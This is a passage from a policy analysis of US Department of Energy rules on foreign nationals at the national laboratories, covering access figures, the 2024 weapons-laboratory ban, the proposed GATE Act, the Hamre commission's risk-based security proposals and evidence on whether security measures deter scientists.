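| Fiscal year | Nationality | Number | What it counts |
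|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese and Russian | Over 8,000 | People with permission to use a laboratory's premises, information or technology |
| 2024 | Chinese | 3,200 | People with approval for access to laboratory sites and projects |
| 2025 | Chinese | About 1,900 | Short-term visits |
| 2025 | Chinese | About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments |
| 2025 | Chinese | About 2,100 | Formal employment |
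| 2025 | Chinese | Over 5,000 | Times that Chinese nationals used shared facilities, in person or remotely |

These numbers cannot show whether access is rising or falling. The first row includes Russians, the last row counts uses rather than people, and it is unclear from the letter whether one person can appear in several categories. The visits and assignments for 2025 add up to 3,200, the same as the total for the year before. The earlier total may have left out employees and facility users, or the match may be a coincidence.

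The Washington Free Beacon published another set of figures, from the office of Senator Joni Ernst, covering September 2021 to August 2024. The totals are 28,028 for Chinese nationals, 1,608 for Russians and 304 for Iranians. It is unclear whether these are counts of people or trips, because the article describes them both ways in consecutive sentences.

The 2,100 employees are probably the most important group, because they stay longest and learn most. They would make up about 4% of the workforce if it is still near its 2014 size of 55,000. Some may be permanent residents, whom the proposed bans would not cover. None of the figures separate sensitive research from work in fields such as astronomy. Cotton and Lee asked Wright how many Chinese nationals had access to export-controlled technology. That number would be a much better measure of the risk than the total.

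### The ban at the weapons laboratories

Congress first wrote limits on visitors from sensitive countries into law in October 1999, according to the legal database Lexaris. The original *50 USC 2652* required DOE to complete a background review before a citizen of one of these countries could go beyond a laboratory's public areas. It also imposed a moratorium on such visits, pending a certification. After the certification, a Chinese scientist who passed the review could still enter.

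In June 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 17–0 for its annual intelligence bill, Section 436 of which would have barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories unless they were permanent residents or had a waiver. DOE told Ambrose that this would have "a significant impact". The House passed a ban that covered only the weapons laboratories. The White House opposed even that, because it would limit talks with Chinese and Russian experts about stopping the spread of weapons.

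Congress adopted the narrower version. Mike Lee told the 2025 hearing that his predecessor as chairman of the Energy Committee had kept section 436 out of the annual defence bill. Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* that the final bill instead updated the screening of foreign visitors at all 17 laboratories.

The enacted ban, codified at 10 U.S.C. § 6222, took effect on 15 April 2025. It bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from non-public facilities that directly support NNSA's work at the weapons laboratories, the weapons production plants or the sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. It does not cover parts of those sites that do no work for NNSA. In its explanatory statement, Congress allows DOE to partition facilities that do both weapons research and basic science, such as the National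 Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser.

The exemptions cover permanent residents, international nuclear inspectors, and participants in certain nonproliferation and counterterrorism exchanges under international agreements. The last exemption addresses much of the White House's objection.

To waive the ban for anyone else, the Secretary of Energy must certify four things to Congress at least 30 days before the visit:

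- Admitting the person serves the national security interests of the United States.
- The person will see no classified or restricted data.
- DOE has consulted other agencies about reducing the risk.
- The background review found no unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of the four countries.

Scientific value alone does not qualify.

### The attempt to extend it to all 17 laboratories

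Cotton revived the wider ban on 11 March 2025 with the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 929* (2025). The bill went to the Energy Committee, which Mike Lee chairs. Fifteen months later, in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), Lee's office accused the committee's Democrats of blocking the bill. Republicans outnumbered Democrats on the committee by eleven to nine at the time of the 2025 hearing, so Democratic opposition may not fully explain why the bill stalled.

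Representative Pat Harrigan introduced the House companion to Cotton's bill in August 2026. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), covers the same five countries as section 436 and also exempts green card holders. It defines an assignee as anyone with access to a laboratory's premises, information or technology for more than 30 days in a row. The bill never mentions employees, but that definition seems wide enough to include them. The bill has no transition period, so a Chinese researcher halfway through an experiment would lose access on the day it became law unless a waiver was ready.

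The waiver would be easier to justify than the one at the weapons laboratories. The Secretary would have to certify that the benefits to the United States outweigh the national security and economic risks, so scientific benefit would count. Congress would learn of the waiver up to 30 days after it was granted, rather than 30 days before. The Secretary would have to consult DOE's intelligence chief and a senior FBI official, but neither would have a veto.

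The ban's strictness would depend on how many waivers the Secretary signed. If a tenth of the roughly 3,400 Chinese assignments and jobs in the fiscal 2025 figures needed a waiver, that would be more than one every working day, not counting visitors or facility users. The bill sets no limit on waivers and no deadline for deciding on them.

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) tried a different method in the intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, which it passed on 20 July. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the bill would withhold national intelligence funds from laboratories that do not restrict nationals of designated countries. A laboratory with little intelligence work could presumably ignore the condition, and the weapons laboratories, which do a lot of it, already have a ban. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for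 Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on the intelligence agencies and on AI contain no equivalent, even though Cotton chairs that committee.

| Measure | Laboratories affected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the 2024 defence act | The three weapons laboratories | In force since April 2025 |
| Section 436 | All 17 | Congress left it out of the 2024 defence act |
| GATE Act, Senate bill | All 17 | No sign of progress beyond the Energy Committee |
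| GATE Act, House companion | All 17 | No sign of progress since its introduction on 13 August 2026 |
| Funding condition in the House intelligence bill | Those that receive national intelligence funds | Through the House committee, but not law |

The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker entry, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors for Harrigan's bill. Both GATE bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

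DOE has not imposed a wider ban on its own authority. In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked Wright to ban Chinese nationals from the laboratories, according to *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office. They were especially worried about AI research, including the Genesis Mission, DOE's project to build a shared AI and supercomputing platform for science. The March order contained no such ban, and Cotton and Lee complained in June that DOE had "not substantially reduced this exposure".

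### Objections at the hearing

Puglisi accepted most of the case for concern. She told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that existing safeguards target intelligence officers and illegal acts, so they miss students and scientists who pass on what they have learned. She added that even an open laboratory that publishes its results has something to steal, because papers often omit the raw data, the practical know-how and the record of what didn't work. These take the most time and money to reproduce.

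She nonetheless opposed shutting Chinese scientists out of the laboratories. She said that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China, because ignoring the problem lets the losses continue and excluding Chinese scientists deprives the United States of foreign-born talent. She proposed a national centre to give institutions open-source information about possible partners, and a pre-check offering a faster route to scientists who accept clear rules on collaboration. She wanted officials to focus on behaviour and to protect the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity. Her scheme would help to expose hidden affiliations, but it would do less about pressure on scientists who have already returned home. She agreed that the pressure on Chinese nationals is immense.

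Richmond worried mainly about open science, meaning research that both sides intend to publish together. A ban by nationality would stop this work as well as sensitive research, whereas the risk matrix restricts particular topics. Risch replied that the United States should never have shared its open science with China, but conceded that it was too late to take it back. Puglisi's point about unpublished know-how partly supports Risch, but it applies much more to battery manufacturing than to particle physics.

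Richmond also reported that 88% of Chinese citizens who graduate in the United States are still in the country after five years, and 81% after ten. This is some evidence against the view that scientists come to learn and then leave. But the figures cover graduates in general, not the people who work at or visit the laboratories.

Cotton stressed that he did not object to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. But many foreign scientists spend years on temporary visas before they become either, and a ban on visa holders would keep them out of the laboratories until then. Senator Angus King asked Dabbar whether the country would lose scientific breakthroughs under a total ban. Dabbar did not estimate the loss and answered that the default should be to refuse access, with waivers for exceptions. King also suspected that universities were a greater risk than the laboratories because they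 have no counterintelligence staff. If he is right, a ban could increase the risk by moving some Chinese researchers to universities, which watch them less closely.

Other threats have nothing to do with foreign citizenship. DOE had dismissed about 1,800 employees the week before the hearing, some of them with high-level clearances. Heinrich said financial distress was probably the leading warning sign that someone is open to recruitment. Richmond had recently received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work in China.

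Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, recalled a scientist, evidently the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, who lost his US clearance in 1950 and went on to help build China's missile programme. Cassidy asked how officials could tell a real security risk from someone who would leave only because the United States had closed off his opportunities. Richmond pointed to background vetting and disclosure of foreign ties, neither of which would reveal much about a person's reasons for leaving.

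## The case that badly designed rules cause the conflict

The Rudman panel believed that the country could have both good science and good security. In 2002 a commission under John Hamre, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, concluded that DOE was putting both at risk by the way it designed and managed its rules. On this view, better rules could make secrets safer and leave most scientists freer to work.

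Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had set up the commission in October 2000, after two scandals at Los Alamos. One was the Wen Ho Lee case. In the other, two hard drives with classified weapons data disappeared, then turned up more than a month later in an area that investigators had already searched twice. The 19 commissioners included a former CIA director, a former presidential science adviser and the former head of a particle accelerator laboratory, according to AIP's *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs* (2002).

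Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, kept the Commission on Science and Security going. According to its summary, he asked it to reject the idea that more security must mean worse science, and to look for ways to get more of both. A panel with those instructions was unlikely to report that the two goals conflict, so its general conclusion is less informative than its account of how particular rules went wrong.

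### Rules for three laboratories, applied to all

In "Science and Security at Risk," a summer 2002 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Hamre wrote that he had expected to deal mainly with the security breaches and DOE's harsh response to them, but came to see a deeper tension within national security itself. The United States needs open collaboration to stay ahead of its opponents and secrecy to stop them from catching up. If he is right, a rule that slows American scientists more than it slows foreign spies harms security as well as science.

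After the scandals, DOE issued controversial department-wide security measures. In Hamre's account, they fell hardest on the weapons laboratories and hurt morale there, but they also applied to laboratories that did no classified work and had very different security needs. DOE had also declared "zero tolerance" for security violations in 1999. The commission thought a sound system had to accept that people make mistakes, according to Secrecy News' *Science and Security in the 21st Century* (2002). Zero tolerance also gives staff a reason to hide their mistakes.

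The commission's other main complaint was that trust between scientists and security staff had collapsed. Security staff thought that scientists did not appreciate the threat and needed detailed rules. Scientists thought that security staff did not understand research and cared more about proving compliance than about protecting secrets. Each side's behaviour confirmed the other's opinion. Hamre added that scientists, like anyone else, have little patience for procedures that are arbitrary and easy to get around.

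Yet scientists and security officials agreed on the basics. The Commission on Science and Security met no scientist who thought protecting national security information was unimportant, and no security official who thought laboratory scientists could do without outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed about what needed protection, how much and by what means. This is the most hopeful part of the diagnosis, because each group has information the other lacks. Scientists know which results matter, and counterintelligence officers know who is trying to get them.

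DOE was also in a poor position to settle the disagreement. It had no system for ranking what it needed to protect across all its sites, so it spent money on security with "no underlying rationale" and without considering the harm to science. Budgets for security and counterintelligence had recently risen a lot, but almost none of the money went into replacing a slow, paper-based system. DOE and NNSA ran separate counterintelligence programmes under separate chiefs, which made little sense because the same spies might visit both kinds of laboratory.

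The commission based its conclusions on field visits and on talking to both sides, and its members had the experience to judge what they heard. Its account of how bad rules weaken security is plausible, but neither its summary nor Hamre's essay identifies a secret that leaked because scientists and security staff had stopped cooperating. Neither one estimates how much the rules reduced research.

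### Directors who answer for both

The commission wanted each laboratory director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer, with control of the security budget and strict accountability for the results. It called a separate security budget controlled by someone else a flawed concept. Its reasoning seems to be that a director responsible for both science and security has to weigh one against the other, which an official responsible only for security has no reason to do.

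Headquarters would set policy and check performance, but leave the methods to each site. The 2015 commission later wanted a similar division of roles for ordinary operations. Counterintelligence officers would investigate, analyse and advise, but not regulate. In return, they would get access to information about foreign nationals at every laboratory, including the open ones. Directors could decide how much advance screening a foreign visitor needed for unclassified work, provided the laboratory still collected good data on who visited.

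Under the commission's plan, scientists would help write the rules. It proposed a laboratory security council under the Deputy Secretary, similar groups at each site, and temporary postings for scientists and security staff at headquarters and other laboratories. Hamre thought this would improve compliance, since he was convinced that scientists protect secrets when the procedures are clear and they have helped write them.

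He argued similarly that DOE should refuse a clearance to a scientist it doesn't trust, and that if it grants one, it should trust the scientist's judgment and check occasionally, selectively and unobtrusively. The commission wanted DOE to use polygraphs as the Defense Department did, mainly to investigate particular suspicions and only sparingly to screen staff.

### Islands in an ocean

Hamre's essay is best known for describing DOE as having a few very sensitive "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified science. The argument for risk-based security is that a department with limited money and investigator time will guard the islands badly if it tries to guard everything.

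The commission also defined risk-based security as a way of making decisions. Each site would list its assets, judge how much harm losing each one would do, and compare the extra protection that another dollar would buy in different places. It would count displaced research among the costs of a security measure. The sites' plans would then feed into a single department-wide plan, with priorities that DOE had worked out with intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

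Even at the weapons laboratories, perhaps 70 to 75% of the work in the 1990s was unclassified, according to the National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999). The three laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors and longer-term assignees in 1998, of whom about 1,824 came from sensitive countries. If counterintelligence staff had to examine every visitor and assignee equally closely, they would have spent less than a third of their time on those from sensitive countries, who worried them most.

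Separating classified from unclassified work is harder than the image of islands in an ocean makes it look. Hamre himself stressed that classified science had come to depend on unclassified science for new ideas, and that fast networks connected research teams around the world. People and data move between the two kinds of work every day, so somebody has to monitor that movement.

### What DOE adopted

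The commission delivered its report in May 2002, and Abraham released it on 20 June. DOE immediately announced that it had "begun to implement" 39 of the 45 recommendations. It could move so quickly because the commission had shared its findings during its 18 months of work. Abraham said the report "validates the approach we were taking in many areas", as quoted in Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* (2002).

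Much of what DOE counted as progress was still on paper. The Department of Energy's *DOE Accomplishments by Recommendation* (2002) lists these among the steps taken by the release date:

- a revised zero-tolerance policy that left room for judgment about penalties
- a revised order on foreign visits and assignments
- a new order on "Official Use Only" information, meant to replace a confusing set of labels
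- a memo urging laboratory directors to take part in the panels that drafted security policy
- a trial of fingerprint logins at headquarters.

The first three were texts DOE had only just finished preparing. The memo fell well short of the council the commission wanted. After the release, the commission's director, Witkowsky, wrote in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that it was still too early to measure any results.

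Some of the reform evidently did not last or never took hold. DOE's risk-based security order dates only from August 2026, 24 years after the commission asked for such a system.

### Classify it or leave it open

The commission also asked the president to reissue an older policy, National Security Decision Directive 189. Physics Today later recounted that in the early 1980s, officials had used export controls and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Scientific societies protested. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

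President Reagan's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985) requires agencies either to classify federally funded fundamental research or to leave it unrestricted, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The policy defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes industrial development, design and production. An agency must decide whether to classify the work before awarding the money, and must review the work periodically afterwards.

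IBM's chief scientist, Lewis Branscomb, pointed out in Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* that the policy covers open work at national laboratories as well as universities. He welcomed it but warned that its exception for statutes left export controls as a second way to restrict unclassified work. The periodic reviews are another weakness because an agency can classify a project halfway through, so a scientist who began in the open may end up unable to publish.

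Branscomb's warning proved correct. Hamre found that by 2002 laboratory staff were limiting their international work because they feared breaking the rules on deemed exports, which treat telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology as exporting it. He also found that too few officials knew about the directive, although it was still in force. In 2008 the Defense Department had to tell its agencies to stop putting security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, according to FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*.

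A sharp line of this kind works only if the secrets are separate from the open science, and the National Academies committee argued in 1999 that they are. It said that spies mainly want detailed designs and the know-how to build things, whereas openness matters most in the underlying science. The committee compared the laboratories to microelectronics companies, which publish research on the properties of materials but keep the design and manufacture of particular devices secret. It also estimated that DOE's laboratories do only 1 to 2% of the world's research and development, and so depend on access to the rest.

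The committee had not, as a group, seen the classified assessments of espionage and said it could not judge the size of the risk. Its claim about overlap rests on how weapons work and is strongest for nuclear weapons, where the basic physics is old and widely known. Publishing the science gives away much more in a field where new ideas are most of what a rival lacks.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, came to a similar view in *Fundamental Research Security*, a 2019 report for the National Science Foundation. By then the concern was foreign influence on university research, especially from China. JASON recommended reaffirming Directive 189 and opposed new intermediate barriers around areas of fundamental research. It proposed treating failure to disclose foreign commitments as a breach of research integrity. This approach regulates researchers' conduct and leaves the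 subject of their research open, but it will not catch someone who discloses everything and still takes knowledge home.

### The official position in 2026

The idea that security need not hold science back is now national policy. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, calls for approaches that "protect without inhibiting" research productivity. It promises common risk-based criteria for reviews, one set of disclosure forms for all agencies, faster clearances and less over-classification. It also proposes more counterintelligence support for research centres, automated vetting of proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects "where appropriate". Monitoring would become another blanket rule if agencies decided it was appropriate everywhere.

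The strategy also aims to attract top scientists from abroad. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* contrasts this with the previous year's National Security Strategy, which warned that recruiting "global talent" undercuts American workers.

DOE officials describe their own system in similar terms. Jay Tilden, who runs DOE's intelligence and counterintelligence office, told a House subcommittee that the weapons laboratories and the science laboratories have different risks, and that tailored rules on foreign access avoid the need for blanket bans (*Testimony of Jay Tilden*, 2025). This position therefore has support beyond scientists.

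In July 2026, however, another DOE official rejected part of the older principle. In *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison*, Ison (2026) told a House committee that the choice between classifying research and leaving it unrestricted had helped build American science but no longer matched the risks. He argued that unclassified work can be risky and that China has exploited the gap between the two categories through recruitment schemes, research institutions with military links and collaborations that serve its own priorities. DOE's risk matrix, updated this year, is meant to fill that gap.

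Hamre's commission supported both Directive 189 and risk-based security, but the two are in tension. The directive has two categories and a presumption of openness, while risk-based security allows as many levels of protection as there are levels of risk. Current policy is closer to the risk-based approach.

### Harmless pieces that add up to a secret

Sorting research by sensitivity can fail even if every individual decision is right, because someone can piece together a secret from unclassified information. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland, who had no access to classified documents, worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing his article, and dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service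 could put far more people and patience into the same kind of search.

Federal classification rules let officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. This protects a file that the government holds, but it can't stop an outsider from compiling the same facts from open sources.

The commission's own proposals go a little further. Hamre complained that DOE's counterintelligence staff worked case by case and did broad analysis only after an incident. He wanted them to look continuously for patterns in the data that laboratories already routinely collect about visitors. An analyst might then notice that one foreign institute had sent people to four laboratories to learn about four parts of the same device, though no single visit looked suspicious. This kind of analysis would not detect someone who only reads journals.

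Defenders of openness can also point to the gap between knowing a principle and building a weapon, where the National Academies committee located the real secrets. Morland did not have the materials and engineering data to make a bomb. No selective rule would close off every useful fragment. To do that, DOE would have to restrict most of the unclassified work at the weapons laboratories and a lot of physics elsewhere, and foreign scientists would still publish their own.

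### Drawing the line too early

Officials have to decide what to protect before they know what will matter. Iraq's secret nuclear programme used technologies and documents dating back to the Manhattan Project, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Older nuclear information had been a fairly low security priority during the Cold War. An official ranking secrets by risk would have put the most advanced warheads at the top. That was sensible with the Soviet Union in mind, but a country trying to build its first bomb could use something much simpler.

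Officials can correct the list over time, since Directive 189 requires periodic reviews and DOE updates its matrix. However, revision works better for rules that are too strict than for rules that are too loose, because officials can open a field they closed by mistake but cannot recall a published paper. This is a serious argument for caution in new fields.

This argument would be decisive if closing a field did no harm in the meantime. The White House accepts that the security implications of some fast-moving technologies are very uncertain, and names AI, biotechnology and quantum technology as fields that could be transformed. It is trying to lead in them so that a breakthrough elsewhere is less likely to surprise the country. That is a bet that speed will protect the United States better than secrecy while nobody knows which results need protecting. It looks like a better bet for research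 that rivals could soon reproduce anyway than for a result that would save them years.

### Vague categories and local judgment

Rules that protect some unclassified work have to define which work they cover, and DOE has done this poorly. The Hamre commission found that "sensitive unclassified information" had no usable definition, that nobody agreed on how to control it, and that laboratories had begun to invent their own labels. A cautious official could apply the category to almost anything. Scientists lost time to the confusion, which also made it harder for security staff to control the information that needed protection.

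The commission proposed abolishing the label and protecting information only through classification or through controls that were clearly defined and based in statute. DOE's risk matrix comes closer to this standard than the old label did, because it names research areas and marks the restricted ones. But it still creates the kind of middle category that Directive 189 was meant to prevent. Such lists are also easier to lengthen than to shorten, because an official who leaves out a field that later proves dangerous will have to explain why, but is unlikely to be questioned for including one unnecessarily.

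Someone still has to apply even a precise list, and on this point the commission's remedies conflict with the views of those who think the laboratories are too open. Hamre wanted to give directors more discretion, whereas Paul Dabbar later complained that DOE's orders leave "too much flexibility and discretion" to officials and laboratory staff, as MeriTalk reported. The commission's safeguard was for DOE to oversee the laboratories rigorously and hold directors to account. That could work for lapses that inspectors can see, such as an unlocked safe. It is much harder to hold a director to account for admitting the wrong visitor if the loss is discovered ten years later or never.

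A ban by nationality avoids the problem because it leaves a director almost nothing to decide. Ison testified that when DOE applied the 2024 statute at the weapons laboratories, everyone it covered lost access except three people with waivers. He presented this as proof that DOE takes such mandates seriously. In the same testimony, he said that DOE was prioritizing controls focused on the highest risks, and warned that blanket prohibitions could harm American science.

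## Do security rules drive scientists away?

The weapons laboratories lost the people the 2024 ban barred. It is harder to tell how many scientists the rules allow in but put off, so that they refuse an offer, resign or never apply. The best evidence comes from Los Alamos in 1999 and 2000, where some foreign and Asian American scientists turned down jobs after the Wen Ho Lee case. The evidence that security rules drive away scientists in general is much weaker, and pay and management could explain much of it.

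### The weapons workforce before the crackdown

The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission, published its report on 1 March 1999, a week before Los Alamos dismissed Lee. The report therefore describes the workforce before DOE tightened its rules. The commission held about 75 focus groups with over 1,000 people and sent a survey to about 10,700 scientists, engineers, technicians and federal staff across the weapons complex. The response rate was 53% overall (5,733 replies) and 72% at Los Alamos.

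Survey respondents rated 24 job features from 1 to 10, first for importance and then for how well their employer provided them. Security rules were not among the 24, so the results don't directly measure how much the rules bothered anyone. But the list included publishing and work travel, which security rules can restrict.

| Feature of the job (importance / how well provided) | Los Alamos | Sandia | Livermore |
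|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting and challenging work | 9.0 / 7.4 | 8.9 / 7.2 | 8.9 / 7.5 |
| Salary | 8.5 / 5.6 | 8.5 / 5.4 | 8.4 / 5.2 |
| Respectful treatment | 8.7 / 6.4 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 8.5 / 6.4 |
| Promotion | 7.8 / 4.8 | 7.5 / 4.8 | 7.9 / 5.2 |
| Opportunity to publish | 6.1 / 7.2 | 5.5 / 7.2 | 6.2 / 6.6 |
| Work travel | 6.3 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.8 | 5.9 / 6.8 |

Pay and promotion fell about three points short of what staff wanted, while publishing and travel scored higher for provision than for importance. This is some evidence that secrecy was not a leading grievance in 1998, when the commission did its fieldwork. However, the averages include technicians and engineers, who cared little about publishing. People with doctorates rated the importance of publishing at 7.3, and the commission did not report their satisfaction separately.

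When asked in an open question what one thing they would change about their jobs, people most often named management and oversight, and their complaints were split about equally between the laboratories' own managers and DOE. Others wanted stable budgets, newer equipment or more colleagues to share the work. Most of these complaints were about the oversight burden, and the 2015 commission heard many of them again.

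The survey reached only people who still worked there, so it missed anyone who had left or never joined. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise partly made up for this by talking to students, professors and placement officers at a dozen colleges and universities. They expressed no hostility to weapons work, but many students knew almost nothing about it. The job market was also very strong. Starting salaries for computer science graduates had risen 12% in a single year, and students in most of the fields the commission wanted expected several offers.

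The commission found that security made recruitment harder in two ways. One was the wait for clearances, which was still holding back recruitment and too often kept new staff on unrelated unclassified work. The commission did not estimate how many recruits the laboratories lost.

The other problem was citizenship. Foreign students made up between 33% and just over 40% of US graduate enrolment in the fields that the weapons programme needed. Reserving classified work for citizens removes all of them from the pool, and may well affect recruitment more than any other security rule. The laboratories did not necessarily go short by the same proportion, because, as the commission noted, they needed only a small part of the national supply.

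Departures from this period tell us little about the effect of security rules, because most of the decline in staff reflects the end of the Cold War. The weapons complex had cut its workforce by about 23% since 1993. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions, while more than 400 left.

### Foreign scientists at Los Alamos in 1999

Three months after Lee's dismissal, the Los Alamos Fellows, a group of 72 senior scientists at the laboratory, tried to document what was happening to their foreign colleagues. According to their report, *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999), the laboratory had 459 foreign nationals in technical jobs, all of them on unclassified work. Of the 340 people who applied for postdoctoral posts between December 1997 and February 1999, 53% were foreign. About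 two fifths of the foreign applicants came from countries on DOE's sensitive list.

The Fellows' most striking evidence is that three of the five top candidates selected for the laboratory's most prestigious fellowships in February 1999 turned the offer down. All five were foreign, and the three who declined, including the two ranked highest, came from sensitive countries (Russia, China and India). The top two told their sponsors that they declined because of the situation at the laboratory.

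Such evidence is rare in this dispute, since particular people refused and gave a reason at the time, but there were only two of them. Wilhelmy does not give the refusal rate for earlier years, and candidates this good have other offers. The Fellows were also arguing against proposed restrictions on foreign staff, so they had an incentive to choose the worst examples.

Their examples help separate exclusion from deterrence. A Russian turbulence researcher badly wanted to stay, but limits on using laboratory funds for foreign nationals prevented Los Alamos from hiring him, and he went to the University of New Mexico. A Chinese spectroscopist was offered a permanent job but turned it down because of the uncertainty and went to the University of Pennsylvania. Los Alamos lost both scientists, but they stayed in the United States, and any estimate of the national loss has to account for cases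 like these.

Supervisors also changed their behaviour. According to Wilhelmy, some of the best mentors of postdoctoral researchers had stopped recruiting foreigners because their future was so uncertain. The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* described the physicist Joe Thompson, whose work was unclassified. One of his foreign scientists had left because he no longer felt comfortable, and Thompson had to withdraw an offer to a postdoctoral candidate he had been trying to recruit for almost a year. A count of refused offers would leave out that candidate and anyone whom cautious supervisors never approached.

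Much of the alarm went beyond the rules themselves. The Fellows said the foreign staff were in a panic and many were looking for other jobs, even though their current positions were probably safe. Congress was then debating much harsher restrictions, and some scientists may have been reacting to what they expected it to do.

### Asian American scientists and the boycott

US citizens of Asian descent faced no new legal barrier to working at the laboratories, so a fall in their numbers would be better evidence of deterrence. In May 1999 the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say* reported that the extent of any ethnic backlash was hard to determine. By the summer of 2000 there were signs of one. Salon's *Secret costs* (2000), relying on a New York Times article, reported that fewer Asian scientists were applying for and accepting jobs at Los Alamos.

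In September 2000 a Los Alamos spokesman, Jim Danneskiold, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* that the laboratory had seen no overall fall in the number or quality of its applicants. But acceptances of its top positions by Asians and Asian Americans had "virtually dried up", according to the article, and more people of all backgrounds were turning down offers. Danneskiold gave no figures. The laboratory had a reason to exaggerate the problem, because it stood to gain from lighter rules, but also a reason to play it down, to seem attractive to recruits. His admission that overall applications had held up makes the rest of his account more believable.

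A more precise but less reliable figure comes from the historian Iris Chang, who wrote, in a passage reposted on a Seton Hall University blog, that no Chinese graduate student from China, Taiwan or the United States applied for the top Los Alamos fellowships in February 2000. Before the Lee case, about half of the ten finalists would have been ethnic Chinese. Chang attributed the absence of applicants to an unofficial boycott. The formal boycott began in March 2000, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002), so if Chang's date is right, applicants were staying away before the organisers' public appeal.

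Two Asian American academic organisations backed the boycott and urged scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories. Richard Mah, a senior manager at Los Alamos, later said the boycott had greatly affected the laboratory's ability to hire Asian Americans, according to CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*. This is fairly good evidence that these scientists stayed away, but security rules were only part of the reason. The organisers objected to the government's treatment of Lee, who spent nine months in solitary confinement, and to what they saw as discrimination in pay and promotion.

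To end the boycott, the laboratories offered to change how they hired and promoted people, and the talks focused on careers and research opportunities. Nothing in CBS News's account of the offer concerns clearances or access rules. But some complaints were about how officials applied security rules. In a New York Times article reposted by the Federation of American Scientists (2001), Aaron Lai, a Taiwanese-born climate researcher at Los Alamos, said that clearance procedures for Asian scientists had recently improved, but that there had been "very strong bias" before.

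The makeup of Livermore's staff hardly changed. GAO found that minorities made up 18% of staff in 1995 and 19% in 2000, with a slight increase among Asian Americans, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet. GAO also found pay gaps, which the laboratories disputed, saying it had ignored education and years of service. The staffing figures are consistent with the reports from Los Alamos, because a laboratory with thousands of employees can lose a year's intake of star postdoctoral researchers without a visible change in its overall makeup. The count also ended only months after the boycott began.

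### Morale, polygraphs and the missing computer scientists

After the two hard drives disappeared from Los Alamos, the Energy Secretary asked two former members of Congress to review what had gone wrong. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, Baker and Hamilton (2000) concluded that morale and productivity were "devastated" and that the laboratory's ability to attract and keep talented people had already suffered. They gave no figures for recruitment or resignations.

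Baker and Hamilton had interviewed dozens of people, but their vivid evidence about morale came from two meetings at Los Alamos on 8 August 2000, attended by members of the weapons design division and the emergency team that used the drives. The FBI was still investigating. Agents had put up crime-scene tape in the offices, and some staff had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers. Few groups of scientists at the laboratories had more reason to be unhappy, although Baker and Hamilton thought the problem affected Los Alamos as a whole.

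Baker and Hamilton blamed the combined effects of the Lee case, the hard-drive investigation and a recent fire. Staff also complained that security rules were inconsistent and kept changing. But Baker and Hamilton's proposals suggest they thought the threat of prosecution did more harm than strict rules. They wanted the criminal investigation to end quickly and zero tolerance to be dropped, but they also recommended considering tighter controls, such as bar codes on classified disks and a requirement for two people to be present.

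At one of the meetings, an employee said that the emphasis on punishment had "lost us 50 percent of computing-science people in the past three years". Nobody checked the number, and the three years began in August 1997, well before Lee's dismissal and the crackdown. The Christian Science Monitor also reported an exodus from the main computer science group, but attributed it to better offers from private companies. This was near the height of the internet boom. Punishment may have helped some people decide to leave, but companies would have hired many of them anyway.

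There is even less evidence on polygraphs. After the Lee case, DOE began requiring them for key laboratory staff, and Baker and Hamilton found strong opposition at Los Alamos on philosophical and scientific grounds. They said polygraphs might be making scientists leave faster, but considered it beyond the scope of their review to weigh that against any gain in security. They did not count refusals or resignations. Despite the strong opposition, hardly anyone may have left over the test, especially among weapons designers, who have few other employers.

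### The unclassified laboratories

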